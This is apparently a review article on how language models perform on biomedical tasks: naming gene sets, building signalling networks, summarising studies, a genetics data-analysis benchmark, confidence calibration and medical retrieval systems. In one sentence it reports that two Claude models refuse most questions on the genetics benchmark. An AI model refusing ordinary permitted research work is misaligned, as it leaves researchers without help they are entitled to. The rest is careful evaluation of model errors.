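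The team first compared the names GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) gave to 1,000 gene sets from the Gene Ontology with the names curators had given them. They used a separate model, SapBERT, to turn the names into vectors and measure how similar they were in meaning. GPT-4's name counted as a close match if it was more similar to the curated name than to 95% of the 11,943 names in that branch of the Gene Ontology.

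By this standard, 60% of GPT-4's names were close matches. About a third of the rest matched a broader category that includes the curated one. The study's main result, 73%, combines both groups.

The standard is fairly lenient. Five percent of 11,943 is almost 600, so a name could pass even if hundreds of other terms were closer to it. For the set "Response to X-ray", GPT-4 proposed "DNA Damage Response and Repair", which is reasonable but doesn't mention X-rays. Broader names can also omit whether genes promote or inhibit a process. GPT-4 called "Negative Regulation of Triglyceride Catabolic Process", a set of genes that slow the breakdown of fat, "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking", which would describe genes that speed up the breakdown equally well.

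But some of the mismatches may not be errors. The curators named one set of immune genes after how dendritic cells grow their branches, while GPT-4 named it after how lymphocytes find their way around the body. The proteins are important for both processes.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 for overconfidence with 100 randomly drawn sets of genes. It declined to name 87% of them.

Random gene sets are a good test because the right response is known in advance. When a model confidently names a set from a real experiment and the database has no match, the name may be wrong, or it may be something the curators missed. Random genes normally have nothing in common to name, so a confident name is almost certainly wrong. The model also can't have memorised an answer, since no paper discusses that particular set.

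This test is easy to fail because most genes have several roles, and a model that looks for a theme among a few dozen of them can usually come up with one, such as "regulation of cell signalling". Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named real sets about as well as GPT-4, but they were also confident about random ones. Someone who had tested only real sets would have rated the three models about equally.

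Random genes sometimes have something in common by chance. Enrichment analysis, the standard method, found a significant match for 15% of the random sets, and GPT-4 gave names to 13%, so it was about as cautious. But the prompt specified exactly what to write if the genes were unrelated. Like the "no right answer" option in *SciHorizon-Gene*, this makes declining easier, so the 87% rate at which GPT-4 declined to name random sets may not carry over to ordinary questions.

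Mixed sets, in which half the genes belong together and half are random, are closer to what a laboratory produces. Every model except Llama 2 gave them lower confidence than real sets. Enrichment analysis usually still reported a significant match, which is correct for half the genes but does not show that the other half are random.

Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's explanations of 20 experimental gene sets. They searched for evidence for up to about ten minutes per statement and counted a sentence as verified only if they found support for every fact in it. They verified 354 sentences (88%). Of the rest, 15 put a gene in the wrong category and 34 were speculation. For example, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate the cell cycle and cell death, but the gene's known role is in forming fat tissue.

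Most of these sentences describe one gene at a time, so the 88% is better evidence about facts than about mechanisms. In one case, GPT-4 named a cluster of 13 interacting proteins "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking", the process by which cells sort material they have taken in, and gave a confidence of 0.85. It described the proteins in turn and acknowledged that two, including the blood-pressure enzyme renin, did not fit. Every sentence about the other proteins could be true even if the cluster does not have that function. Finding out whether it does would require an experiment.

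The reviewers could not verify some sentences, including the claim that renin "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes". The hedge makes this claim almost impossible to disprove but still makes renin appear to belong in the explanation. A model can produce cautious wording like this without assessing the evidence.

Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 300 gene sets from experiments. It confidently named 133, and for 97 of those, enrichment analysis had found no adequate match. These 97 are where a language model could be most useful, since the database has nothing to offer. They are also the hardest to check, and it makes more sense to treat the names as hypotheses than as findings. (GeneAgent, a later system covered below, has a model check such explanations against databases.)

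### Whether the links are right

*Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get causal steps right, which a name such as "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking" does not contain. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the molecules from three signalling networks and had to supply the links between them, including whether each link stimulates or inhibits its target. One network controls hypertrophy, the enlargement of heart muscle cells, and the others cover fibroblasts and how cells respond to mechanical force. Researchers had built the original networks by hand from published experiments and checked the networks' predictions against further experiments.

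The models recovered links near the start of the chains, where a signal reaches a receptor on the cell's surface. They often missed links further down, where the signal switches genes on or off, and links specific to one type of cell. Tewari and colleagues note that the original networks come from experiments in particular cells, while the models presumably draw on the whole literature. A model that combines findings from many tissues will tend to produce a generic network, and is most likely to miss the links that distinguish, for example, a heart cell from a skin cell.

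Asking the models again did not recover the whole hypertrophy network, which has 191 links between 106 molecules. Each of the three models had ten attempts, and 33 links (17%) were missing from all 30.

Extra links are harder to assess. Any of the 106 molecules could act on any other or on itself, which makes 106² = 11,236 possible links, of which only 191 are in the network. A program that predicted no links would therefore be right about 11,045 of them, an accuracy of 98.3%. Precision, the share of a model's links that are in the original network, is more informative, but it counts even a real link as false if the researchers who built the network left it out. Claude and GPT produced many of the same extra links. Some of these may be real interactions that scientists discovered after the network was built, or the two models may have learned the same mistake.

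Tewari and colleagues found no consistent bias towards or away from inhibitory links across the three networks. In the hypertrophy network, 13.6% of links are inhibitory, compared with 8.3% of Claude's links, 10.7% of GPT's and 9.5% of Gemini's. These percentages don't show how often the models reverse a link, because a model could produce the right number of inhibitory links (about 26) and still have every one in the wrong place.

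The team also used the networks to simulate how the cell responds to a disturbance, such as a drug that blocks one molecule. The models' networks made worse predictions than the hand-built ones.

The signalling tests used older versions of all three models. For the final version of the study, the team added a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. These models listed the chemical reactions well, but the lists were not good enough to predict which nutrients the bacteria can grow on. The prediction method, flux balance analysis, calculates whether a set of reactions can turn a nutrient into everything the cell needs. If one essential reaction is missing, the calculated growth can be zero even when the rest of the list is correct.

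### Summaries that go beyond the study

Retrieval should help with missing conditions, because a good passage identifies the cells, animals or patients studied, but the model has to keep that information in its answer. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models do so when they summarise a text in the prompt.

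One study examined almost 5,000 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. It checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. For example, a paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of adults over 65. A summary that reads "The drug lowers blood pressure" turns that past result into a general rule and drops the age group.

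Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models' conclusions were inaccurate in up to 73% of cases. The models differed widely, and Claude stayed closer to the original texts than most. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse, so there is no reason to assume that later models have solved the problem.

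Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles by people. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probabilities:

odds = probability / (1 − probability)

If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would be 4.85 × 0.25 = 1.21, or a probability of 55%. That is less than three times 20%, though still a large difference. PsyPost notes that experts wrote the human summaries. Journalists or students might have generalised more.

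Asking for accuracy made the summaries less reliable. Healthcare in Europe quotes Peters as saying that users may expect a more reliable summary if they tell ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but that the findings "prove the opposite". The study tried only a few kinds of prompt, so a more specific instruction, such as to state the population and dose for every result, might work better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

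These results matter for retrieval because the models had the source text, so the errors did not come from missing information, failed recall or a bad search. The first three premises of the argument for retrieval held, but the fourth, that the model uses the passage properly, did not. A citation may not do much to help readers catch such errors, because it would lead to a real paper on the right drug with a positive result.

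Some of the overgeneralisation starts with scientists. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" without specifying how many people benefit or which ones, and that models frequently write the same way. A cardiologist may read the sentence as a claim about certain patients, while a patient may take it to mean that statins work for everyone. A model can therefore copy a sentence accurately from an abstract and still mislead the person who asked.

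A broad claim can also be true. The drug in the example may well lower blood pressure in younger adults, but the trial provides no direct evidence that it does.

### When the answer has to come from data

For some questions, there is no passage to retrieve because the answer depends on newly collected data. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which OpenAI released in June 2026, contains 129 problems in genetics and related areas of biology and medicine. A model receives data files, a short description of an experiment and a quantity to estimate, then writes and runs its own analysis code.

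One problem concerns an invented gene, DRX1. A child has the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and then with a probability of one in four. A person of African ancestry has had a negative carrier test. The model has to estimate the chance that this person is a carrier anyway, and the chance of an affected child with a partner drawn from a given list. It has to get through three stages:

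1. It works out who in the raw data is a carrier. Some measurements look like a missing piece of DRX1 but come from similar DNA elsewhere in the genome.
2. It uses control samples to estimate how often the test misses a carrier. The test is worse at detecting one type of fault in people of African ancestry, so a single rate for everyone gives the wrong answer.
3. It estimates the share of carriers among all the potential partners. Only some of them have been tested, and they are not typical of the rest.

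The correct answers are 3.96% for the person and 0.277% for the child. All the difficult steps come before the final calculation, which is simple. If 28% of the potential partners are carriers, the child's risk is 0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.00277.

A model can give a known fact, such as a gene's location, in one step if it has memorised it, or look it up if it has a database. For DRX1, by contrast, a search could return a good explanation of how to calculate carrier risk, but no paper or database can show that the tested partners in this file are unrepresentative.

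The data are simulated, so Li and Ho can calculate the correct answer and confirm that plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different numbers. With real data, two competent analysts might make different but defensible choices. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems, and the team redesigned those whose data did not determine a single answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports the reviewers' estimate that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours.

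The best score in June was 31.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, but only 3.7% with its reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 4.9%.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model a score of 37.1% on the benchmark. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, higher than in June. Comparing the new model with this updated score is fairer, and shows an improvement of about five points rather than the eight or nine suggested by the June score. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. In June the company had written that models might reach the top of the benchmark by the end of the year, but the new model's score is still far below that.

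A model can get most of each analysis right and still score low, because only the final answer counts. Each problem has between 3 and 13 decision points (median six), where a plausible wrong choice changes the result. If a model made each of six choices correctly 81% of the time, and the choices were independent, it would solve 0.81⁶ = 28% of the problems, about the share GPT-5.6 Sol solved in June.

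Li and Ho found that models often notice a problem in the data but don't change the analysis to deal with it. The stronger models differ from the weaker ones mainly in acting on what they notice. In one problem, models must estimate how a drug affects survival when patients start taking it at different times. A biomarker influences who starts treatment, and the treatment then changes the biomarker. GPT-5.5 accounted for the start dates but not for this feedback. It therefore treated an association as causal, because its estimate mixed the drug's effect with differences between the patients who took it and those who didn't.

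GPT-5.6 Sol excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug, then gave the others different weights. Patients who started treatment even though their biomarker made this unlikely counted for more, which makes the treated and untreated groups more alike. Both models produced a complete analysis with a definite number, and a reader who saw only the numbers could not tell which to trust.

### Measuring confidence

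A confidence score could help with this if it were well calibrated. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of right answers in each group. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right. Its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 points below its stated confidence. A well-calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

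Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the same model also gives 30 answers with 60% confidence and 18 are right. The gap in that group is zero, and the ECE is (10/40) × 30 + (30/40) × 0 = 7.5 points.

Despite this seemingly small error, the model's confidence is useless for choosing between its answers, because the model is right 60% of the time in both groups. Even an ECE of zero doesn't guarantee useful scores. If a model gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. ECE also uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, which is usually more dangerous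 in medicine.

The result also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, as Hu and colleagues did. In a sample of 100 real gene sets, GPT-4 gave 98% of its names a confidence of at least 0.80. In the larger test, 73% of its names matched the curators', or 60% without the broader categories. As probabilities of being right, these scores would be too high. But the prompt told GPT-4 to base its score on how many of the genes take part in the named process. A score of 0.85 might therefore mean that most of the genes fit, and it would be a mistake to read it as an 85% chance that the curators would agree.

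Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the same answer comes back. This measures consistency, so a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer will still score high. Tewari and colleagues ran each model ten times, so a link that appeared in nine attempts had a confidence of 90%. They warn that the result is very sensitive to the temperature setting. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer each time, and a wrong link could appear in all ten attempts because there was so little randomness.

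Questions with published answers are also a poor test of how a model handles uncertainty in research, because the model may have seen the answers. OpenAI's internal test Bio-Probe avoids this by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis.

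This is close to what a researcher would want from a calibrated model, but 21 results are too few to measure calibration well. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every hypothesis a 70% chance, about 15 would be supported on average, but any number from 11 to 18 would be unsurprising. A test this size could show that a model is badly overconfident, but it could not distinguish good calibration from fairly good calibration.

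Retrieval could raise or lower a model's confidence. A passage that states the answer gives the model a good reason to be more certain, but one about a different gene with a similar name could make it more certain of something false. Conflicting passages should lower its confidence, if the search returns both sides.

A little evidence suggests that retrieval can make a model more selective about which questions it answers, as it seemed to do for GPT-4o on the database questions in the *EMBL AI Librarian* test. The literature tool rarely returned what those questions needed, and finding nothing useful may prompt a model to abstain instead of guessing. Search results that are relevant but wrong don't give the model this reason to abstain.

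## Where retrieval fails between the search and the answer

Retrieval can correct an answer only if the search returns the right information and the model uses it. Most tests of medical retrieval systems score only the final answer, so they can't show which step failed. In a 2026 scoping review, Zhao, Miao and colleagues found that evaluations in health care rarely examine the retrieved evidence in detail.

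In the Yale-led study *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 doctors and medical trainees made 80,502 judgments about a typical retrieval system and the answers it produced.

### How the study separated the steps

The team used 200 questions. Half came from *K-QA* (2024), a collection of questions patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform. The other half came from practice material for the US medical licensing exam, and most of these describe a patient at length before asking for a diagnosis, test or treatment.

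Each question had a list of essential facts that a complete answer must include. For a question about which drugs a pregnant woman with ulcerative colitis should not take, the essential facts are that methotrexate and thalidomide are both ruled out. The names of safer drugs are useful but not essential. People had already compiled the lists for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted the lists for the exam questions from experts' explanations. The 200 questions had 1,925 essential facts, or almost ten each.

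Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question with and without retrieval. The retriever, MedCPT, searched PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls (a collection of review articles for clinicians), and the 16 highest-ranked passages went into the prompt. Kim and colleagues chose this design because it was widely used. MedCPT was the most common retriever in their survey of 29 published medical systems.

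The annotators answered four kinds of question:

| Step | What the annotators decided | Judgments (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Does this passage support this essential fact? | 30,800 |
| Selection | Did this reference come from this passage? | 26,000 |
| Factuality | Is this statement in the answer true? | 16,000 |
| Completeness | Does the answer include this essential fact? | 7,700 |

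Nine residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, judged the answers. Nine medical students and recent graduates judged the passages and references.

### What the search returned

Only 21.7% of the passages were relevant, meaning they fully or partly supported at least one essential fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered only 33% of the essential facts. The 80% success rate in the earlier invented example looks high by comparison.

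The search did worse on exam questions, where 15% of retrieved passages were relevant, than on patient questions, where 28% were. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of exam questions and 63% of patient questions.

Finding useful passages for an exam question is hard when the question describes a patient's condition without naming it. One question describes a one-year-old girl with worsening seizures, many pale patches on her skin and a thickened plaque on her lower back, and asks what is most strongly associated with her condition, which is tuberous sclerosis. A useful passage would be about tuberous sclerosis and might mention few of the girl's details, while a passage about another child with seizures could match the question's wording better.

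Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R2MED*, tested 15 retrievers on 876 questions of this kind, in which the reader has to infer something before the relevant documents become obvious. They scored each ranking with nDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. For documents that are simply relevant or not, it works like this:

score = 100 × (sum of 1 / log₂(rank + 1) for relevant documents in the top ten) / (highest possible sum)

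If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when the document comes first, 50 when it comes third and 0 when it is not in the top ten. The best retriever, NV-Embed-v2, averaged 31.4, compared with 63.2 on a standard set of search tests. BM25 averaged 15.1 and MedCPT 9.0. MedCPT scored 2.0 on exam questions about diagnosis. Re-rankers helped the weaker retrievers but not the best one.

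A better retriever might therefore have given GPT-4o and Llama better passages. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing MedCPT with either BM25 or a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding, and measuring Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. None of the three was consistently the best.

Some of the "irrelevant" passages were on the right topic. In an example from the annotators' training, the essential fact is that people with diabetes should avoid sweets, and the correct label for a passage advising them to limit sweets to once or twice a week is "no support". Under this rule, a passage that contradicts the expected answer counts as irrelevant even if it is right. The 21.7% is therefore the share of passages that would help a model give the expected answer, and the share that a doctor would find worth reading may be higher.

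A search can also improve answers even when it often misses the right document. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on unusual cases that clinical guidelines don't cover. Most retrievers ranked the correct case report first less than half the time, but retrieval still clearly improved the answers. With five retrieved reports in its prompt, GPT-5.2 did better than specialised medical models given the correct report. Models answered these questions poorly from memory, so they had more to gain from even an unreliable search.

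### Which passages the models cited

GPT-4o and Llama both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. They also added references that were not among the 16 passages. These are the averages per answer:

| References per answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| References the model added | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.5 |

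Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, compared with 43% for Llama. Random picks would have been relevant about 22% of the time, so both models showed some ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. However, GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama cited only 28%.

The search partly explains the low share of relevant citations. For 31% of the questions it found nothing relevant, so any retrieved passage that a model cited was irrelevant. If GPT-4o cited as many passages for these questions as for the others, about 60% of its citations were relevant when the search had found something relevant (0.41 / 0.69). That is still weak, but better than the 41% for all questions. Ideally, a model given 16 irrelevant passages would cite none of them, but the models seldom seem to have done that.

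A citation also does not reliably show that a model used the cited passage. A model can take a fact from one passage and cite another, or cite a passage for something it would have written anyway. SourceCheckup has the same limitation.

The prompt allowed the models to add outside references. The researchers searched online for these added references and could not find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. Many of the missing references had invented titles, authors or journals. They accounted for about 1% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's. Llama invented more than one reference per answer, even though its prompt contained 16 real documents. OpenScholar's numbered citations avoid this problem.

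### False statements

With retrieval, the share of answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for each model.

GPT-4o's drop looks much larger when measured by answer than by statement because an answer counts as error-free only if every statement in it is true. The answers contained about 20 statements on average. If each statement had an independent 98% chance of being true, 67% of answers (0.98²⁰) would be free of errors. If the chance were 97.5%, 60% would be.

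The drop from 68% to 62% is a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and Kim and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. If, for example, retrieval made 30 correct answers wrong and 18 wrong answers correct, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. On the full set of exam questions they sampled from, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, though Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%.

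The doctors often disagreed about which statements were false. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement (alpha) was 0.512 for factuality, compared with 0.757 for the relevance of passages, 0.742 for completeness and 0.926 for matching references to passages. If two doctors each marked 5% of statements as false, they would disagree on 9.5% of all statements by chance alone. With an alpha of 0.512, they would disagree on 4.6%, and both would mark another 2.7% as false.

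The study's absolute error rates are therefore uncertain. The comparison between answers with and without retrieval is more reliable, because the same doctor judged all four answers to a question. An unusually strict doctor would have been strict with all of them.

False statements were more common when the model cited an irrelevant passage:

| What the statement cited | GPT-4o, true statements | Llama 3.1 8B, true statements |
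|---|---|---|
| A relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A reference the model added | 96.4% | 85.0% |

Of Llama's statements that cited an irrelevant passage, 14.5% were false, more than twice the rate for those that cited a relevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, with 4.8% false when the passage was irrelevant and 2.9% when it was relevant. The irrelevant passages may not have caused all the extra errors, because a difficult question can lead both to a poor search and to mistakes the model would have made anyway.

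In some cases the passages clearly did cause the error. When a patient asked "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. These presumably came from Wikipedia, which supplied more passages to the collection than PubMed did. Llama described the comic-book character and did not answer the medical question.

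Another patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. With retrieval, GPT-4o replied that 400 mg was the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies had given adults a single 400 mg dose, but to compare products or assess safety, not to find the safest dose. The search found papers on the right drug, but the model turned a dose that researchers often use into a recommendation. A reader who checked the citations would see 400 mg in the papers and might well take the answer as confirmed.

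Passages can also change how a model interprets the question. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness when they answered from memory. With retrieval, they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the passages discussed trends across the population. In another case, GPT-4o had correctly treated a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal, but called it abnormal after a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case in the question.

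### Omitted facts

Retrieval made answers less complete, even though it gave the models more material. The average share of essential facts in an answer fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama. The share of answers that included every essential fact fell by 2.5 points for both models.

Kim and colleagues divided the essential facts into three groups and compared how many of them each model mentioned without and with retrieval:

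| Where the essential fact was | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage that the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Only in passages that the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| In none of the passages | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The gains in the first row and the losses in the second partly result from how the groups are defined. Models often cite the passage containing a fact when they mention it, and an answer that omits the fact does not need that citation. The last row does not have this problem because it depends only on what the search returned.

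This row is also the most worrying, because Llama mentioned 51% of these facts from memory but only 45% when its prompt contained 16 passages about other things. Its weights were the same, so it had not lost any knowledge. The passages probably made their own contents more likely to appear in the answer, in place of facts the model would otherwise have recalled. For example, if a search about clopidogrel returned only papers on the CYP2C19 gene, a model might explain the gene well but omit the bleeding risk, which it would have mentioned without the papers.

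Checking citations will not reveal this kind of omission, because every statement in the answer can be true and have a good source. To notice it, a reader would have to know already what was missing.

Other studies disagree about how retrieval affects completeness. Kim and colleagues cite one on eye-care questions in which the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.27 out of 5, and another on clinical questions in which retrieval made answers more complete. *K-QA* found that GPT-3.5 with retrieval from medical sources and worked examples in its prompt hallucinated the least of all the set-ups tested, but its completeness fell by roughly 5%, according to Kim and colleagues' summary. Counting only false statements would have missed this drop in completeness.

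### Whether the search or the model is the weaker part

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence. They tested five openly available models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, using four search methods and four collections of passages. Retrieval usually changed the scores by no more than one or two points. The choice of collection also mattered little, even though one was PubMed and another was Yahoo Answers, a website where members of the public answered each other's questions.

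But the scores would also hardly change if every search method returned mostly unhelpful passages, as the Yale study's annotators found with a standard search. The exception in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' results supports this explanation. On BioASQ questions, whose answers come from PubMed papers, passages from PubMed raised Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-L score from 21.7 to 27.4. The same small model could evidently use passages when the collection contained the relevant information and the search found it.

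In Kim and colleagues' study, about 67% of the essential facts never reached the prompt, and GPT-4o failed to cite about half of the relevant passages that did. Improving only how the model uses passages would therefore leave most of the essential facts out of its answers, unless it could supply them from its training.

### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tested two repairs that developers can add without retraining the retriever or the model that writes the answer.

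**Query reformulation** replaces the original question with a new search query. The model first answers the question from memory, explaining its reasoning step by step, and the system then searches with that explanation. For the girl with seizures, the explanation might name tuberous sclerosis, which gives the retriever something specific to match. For a short patient question, it can add medical terms that the patient did not use. An explanation of how people get the rash from poison ivy would probably have kept the comic-book character out of the results.

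**Evidence filtering** removes passages after the search. A second model reads the question with one passage at a time and answers "Yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence or "No" if it doesn't. Only the passages marked "Yes" go into the prompt.

The idea of searching with the model's reasoning comes from *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2025), which reports improvements of up to 6.1% over models without retrieval. That system also has a filter, but its training labels were based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Kim and colleagues trained their filter on annotators' judgments of 3,200 passages.

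With reformulated queries, the share of passages that the trained filter marked as relevant rose from 13% to 32% on questions from the exam benchmark MedQA. Many of the missing passages had therefore been in the collection, but the original queries had not retrieved them. The filter makes mistakes, so these percentages are less reliable than the annotators' judgments.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with other methods that search using a drafted answer or passage. Drafts by GPT-4o raised BM25's score from 15.1 to as much as 37.7, and the best retriever's from 31.4 to 41.7. Models that gave more correct answers also wrote drafts that led to better searches. A model that drafts the wrong diagnosis will search for evidence about the wrong disease, which is a weakness of the method. Letting the model search while it worked on its draft helped only a little, raising the score from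 36.8 to 38.2 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

Filtering proved difficult even for a model trained to do it. GPT-4o, without special training, found only 32% of the relevant passages. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to filter found 66%, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. A typical set of 16 passages contained about 3.5 relevant ones. At these rates, the trained filter would keep about 2.3 relevant passages and 1.6 irrelevant ones. It would remove almost 11 irrelevant passages, but also about one relevant passage.

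With both repairs, Llama's accuracy was well above its score without retrieval on several benchmarks. It rose from 52.8% to 64.8% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and from 13.6% to 21.8% on the much harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two tests but did not improve on three easier ones, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

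These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so they somewhat overstate performance. Some of the improvement on MedMCQA also came from standard retrieval, which had already brought Llama's accuracy to 62.0% with 32 passages. The repairs added less than three points. They made a bigger difference on MedQA, where standard retrieval with 32 passages lowered Llama's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.6% and the repairs raised it to 74.0%.

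On the three easier tests, standard retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at every setting, from one passage to 32. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra text can distract a strong model more than it helps.

A developer would therefore have little reason to add even the repaired retrieval system to improve accuracy on questions that a model already answers well from memory. Results could differ for questions about things the model has never learned, or for a system with another document collection or a better retriever, since Kim and colleagues examined only one standard design in detail.

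Such a system would still provide sources, which may be reason enough to use it. But about two in five of the passages the filter kept were irrelevant, and the model can still cite them.

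## When retrieval raises accuracy and when it lowers it

In the Yale study, standard retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on three medical tests, so it must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The first premise of the argument for retrieval is that models make errors because they lack information or recall it badly, but if that were the only cause, extra passages would rarely do harm. Retrieval raises overall accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils.

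### The break-even accuracy

Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory, r the chance that retrieval repairs a wrong answer, and m the chance that it overturns a right one. Retrieval adds (1 − a)r right answers and removes am:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − am

The change is zero when the two terms are equal, which happens at this accuracy:

break-even accuracy = r / (r + m)

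Suppose retrieval corrects 20% of the answers a model would get wrong from memory (r = 0.20) and spoils 5% of those it would get right (m = 0.05). The break-even accuracy is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. A model that is right 60% of the time from memory gains 0.40 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 points. A model that is right 95% of the time changes by 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0375, a loss of 3.75 points. Both models have the same r and m, but so few of the second model's answers start out wrong that retrieval spoils more answers than it corrects.

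Both r and m vary with the model and the question. Repairs are more likely when the collection contains the answer, the search finds it and the model uses it correctly. Damage is more likely when the passages are irrelevant and the model relies on them anyway. A stronger model may be less affected by irrelevant passages, which would lower m and raise its break-even point.

Most studies report only accuracy with and without retrieval. These two figures aren't enough to calculate both r, the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and m, the share of right answers that it makes wrong, but they do give a minimum for one of them. If accuracy without retrieval is a and retrieval raises it by d, then r is at least d / (1 − a). If retrieval lowers it by d, then m is at least d / a.

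### MedRAG's gains came mostly from research questions

The best-known evidence for medical retrieval is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from 2023 models. Xiong and colleagues tested their MedRAG toolkit on MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 multiple-choice questions they drew from five existing sets. Three sets come from medical exams. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions about research findings.

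Six models answered each question step by step, first from memory and then with 32 passages from PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks and Wikipedia. The search used only the question, not the answer options, because people with real questions don't have a list of possible answers.

Xiong and colleagues reported improvements of up to 18%. This is a relative figure, for GPT-3.5, whose average score rose by 10.9 points. The results by question set are more informative:

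| Question set | Number of questions | GPT-4, memory → retrieval | GPT-3.5, memory → retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 1,089 | 89.4% → 87.2% | 72.9% → 75.5% |
| MedQA (exams) | 1,273 | 84.0% → 82.8% | 65.0% → 66.6% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 4,183 | 69.9% → 66.7% | 55.3% → 58.0% |
| PubMedQA (research) | 500 | 39.6% → 70.6% | 36.0% → 67.4% |
| BioASQ (research) | 618 | 84.3% → 92.6% | 74.3% → 90.3% |
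| Average of the five sets | | 73.4% → 80.0% | 60.7% → 71.6% |

GPT-4's average rose by 6.5 points even though its score fell on all three exam sets. The average gives PubMedQA's 500 questions the same weight as MedMCQA's 4,183. If every question counted equally, GPT-4 would have gained only 0.4 points and GPT-3.5 would have gained 5.5.

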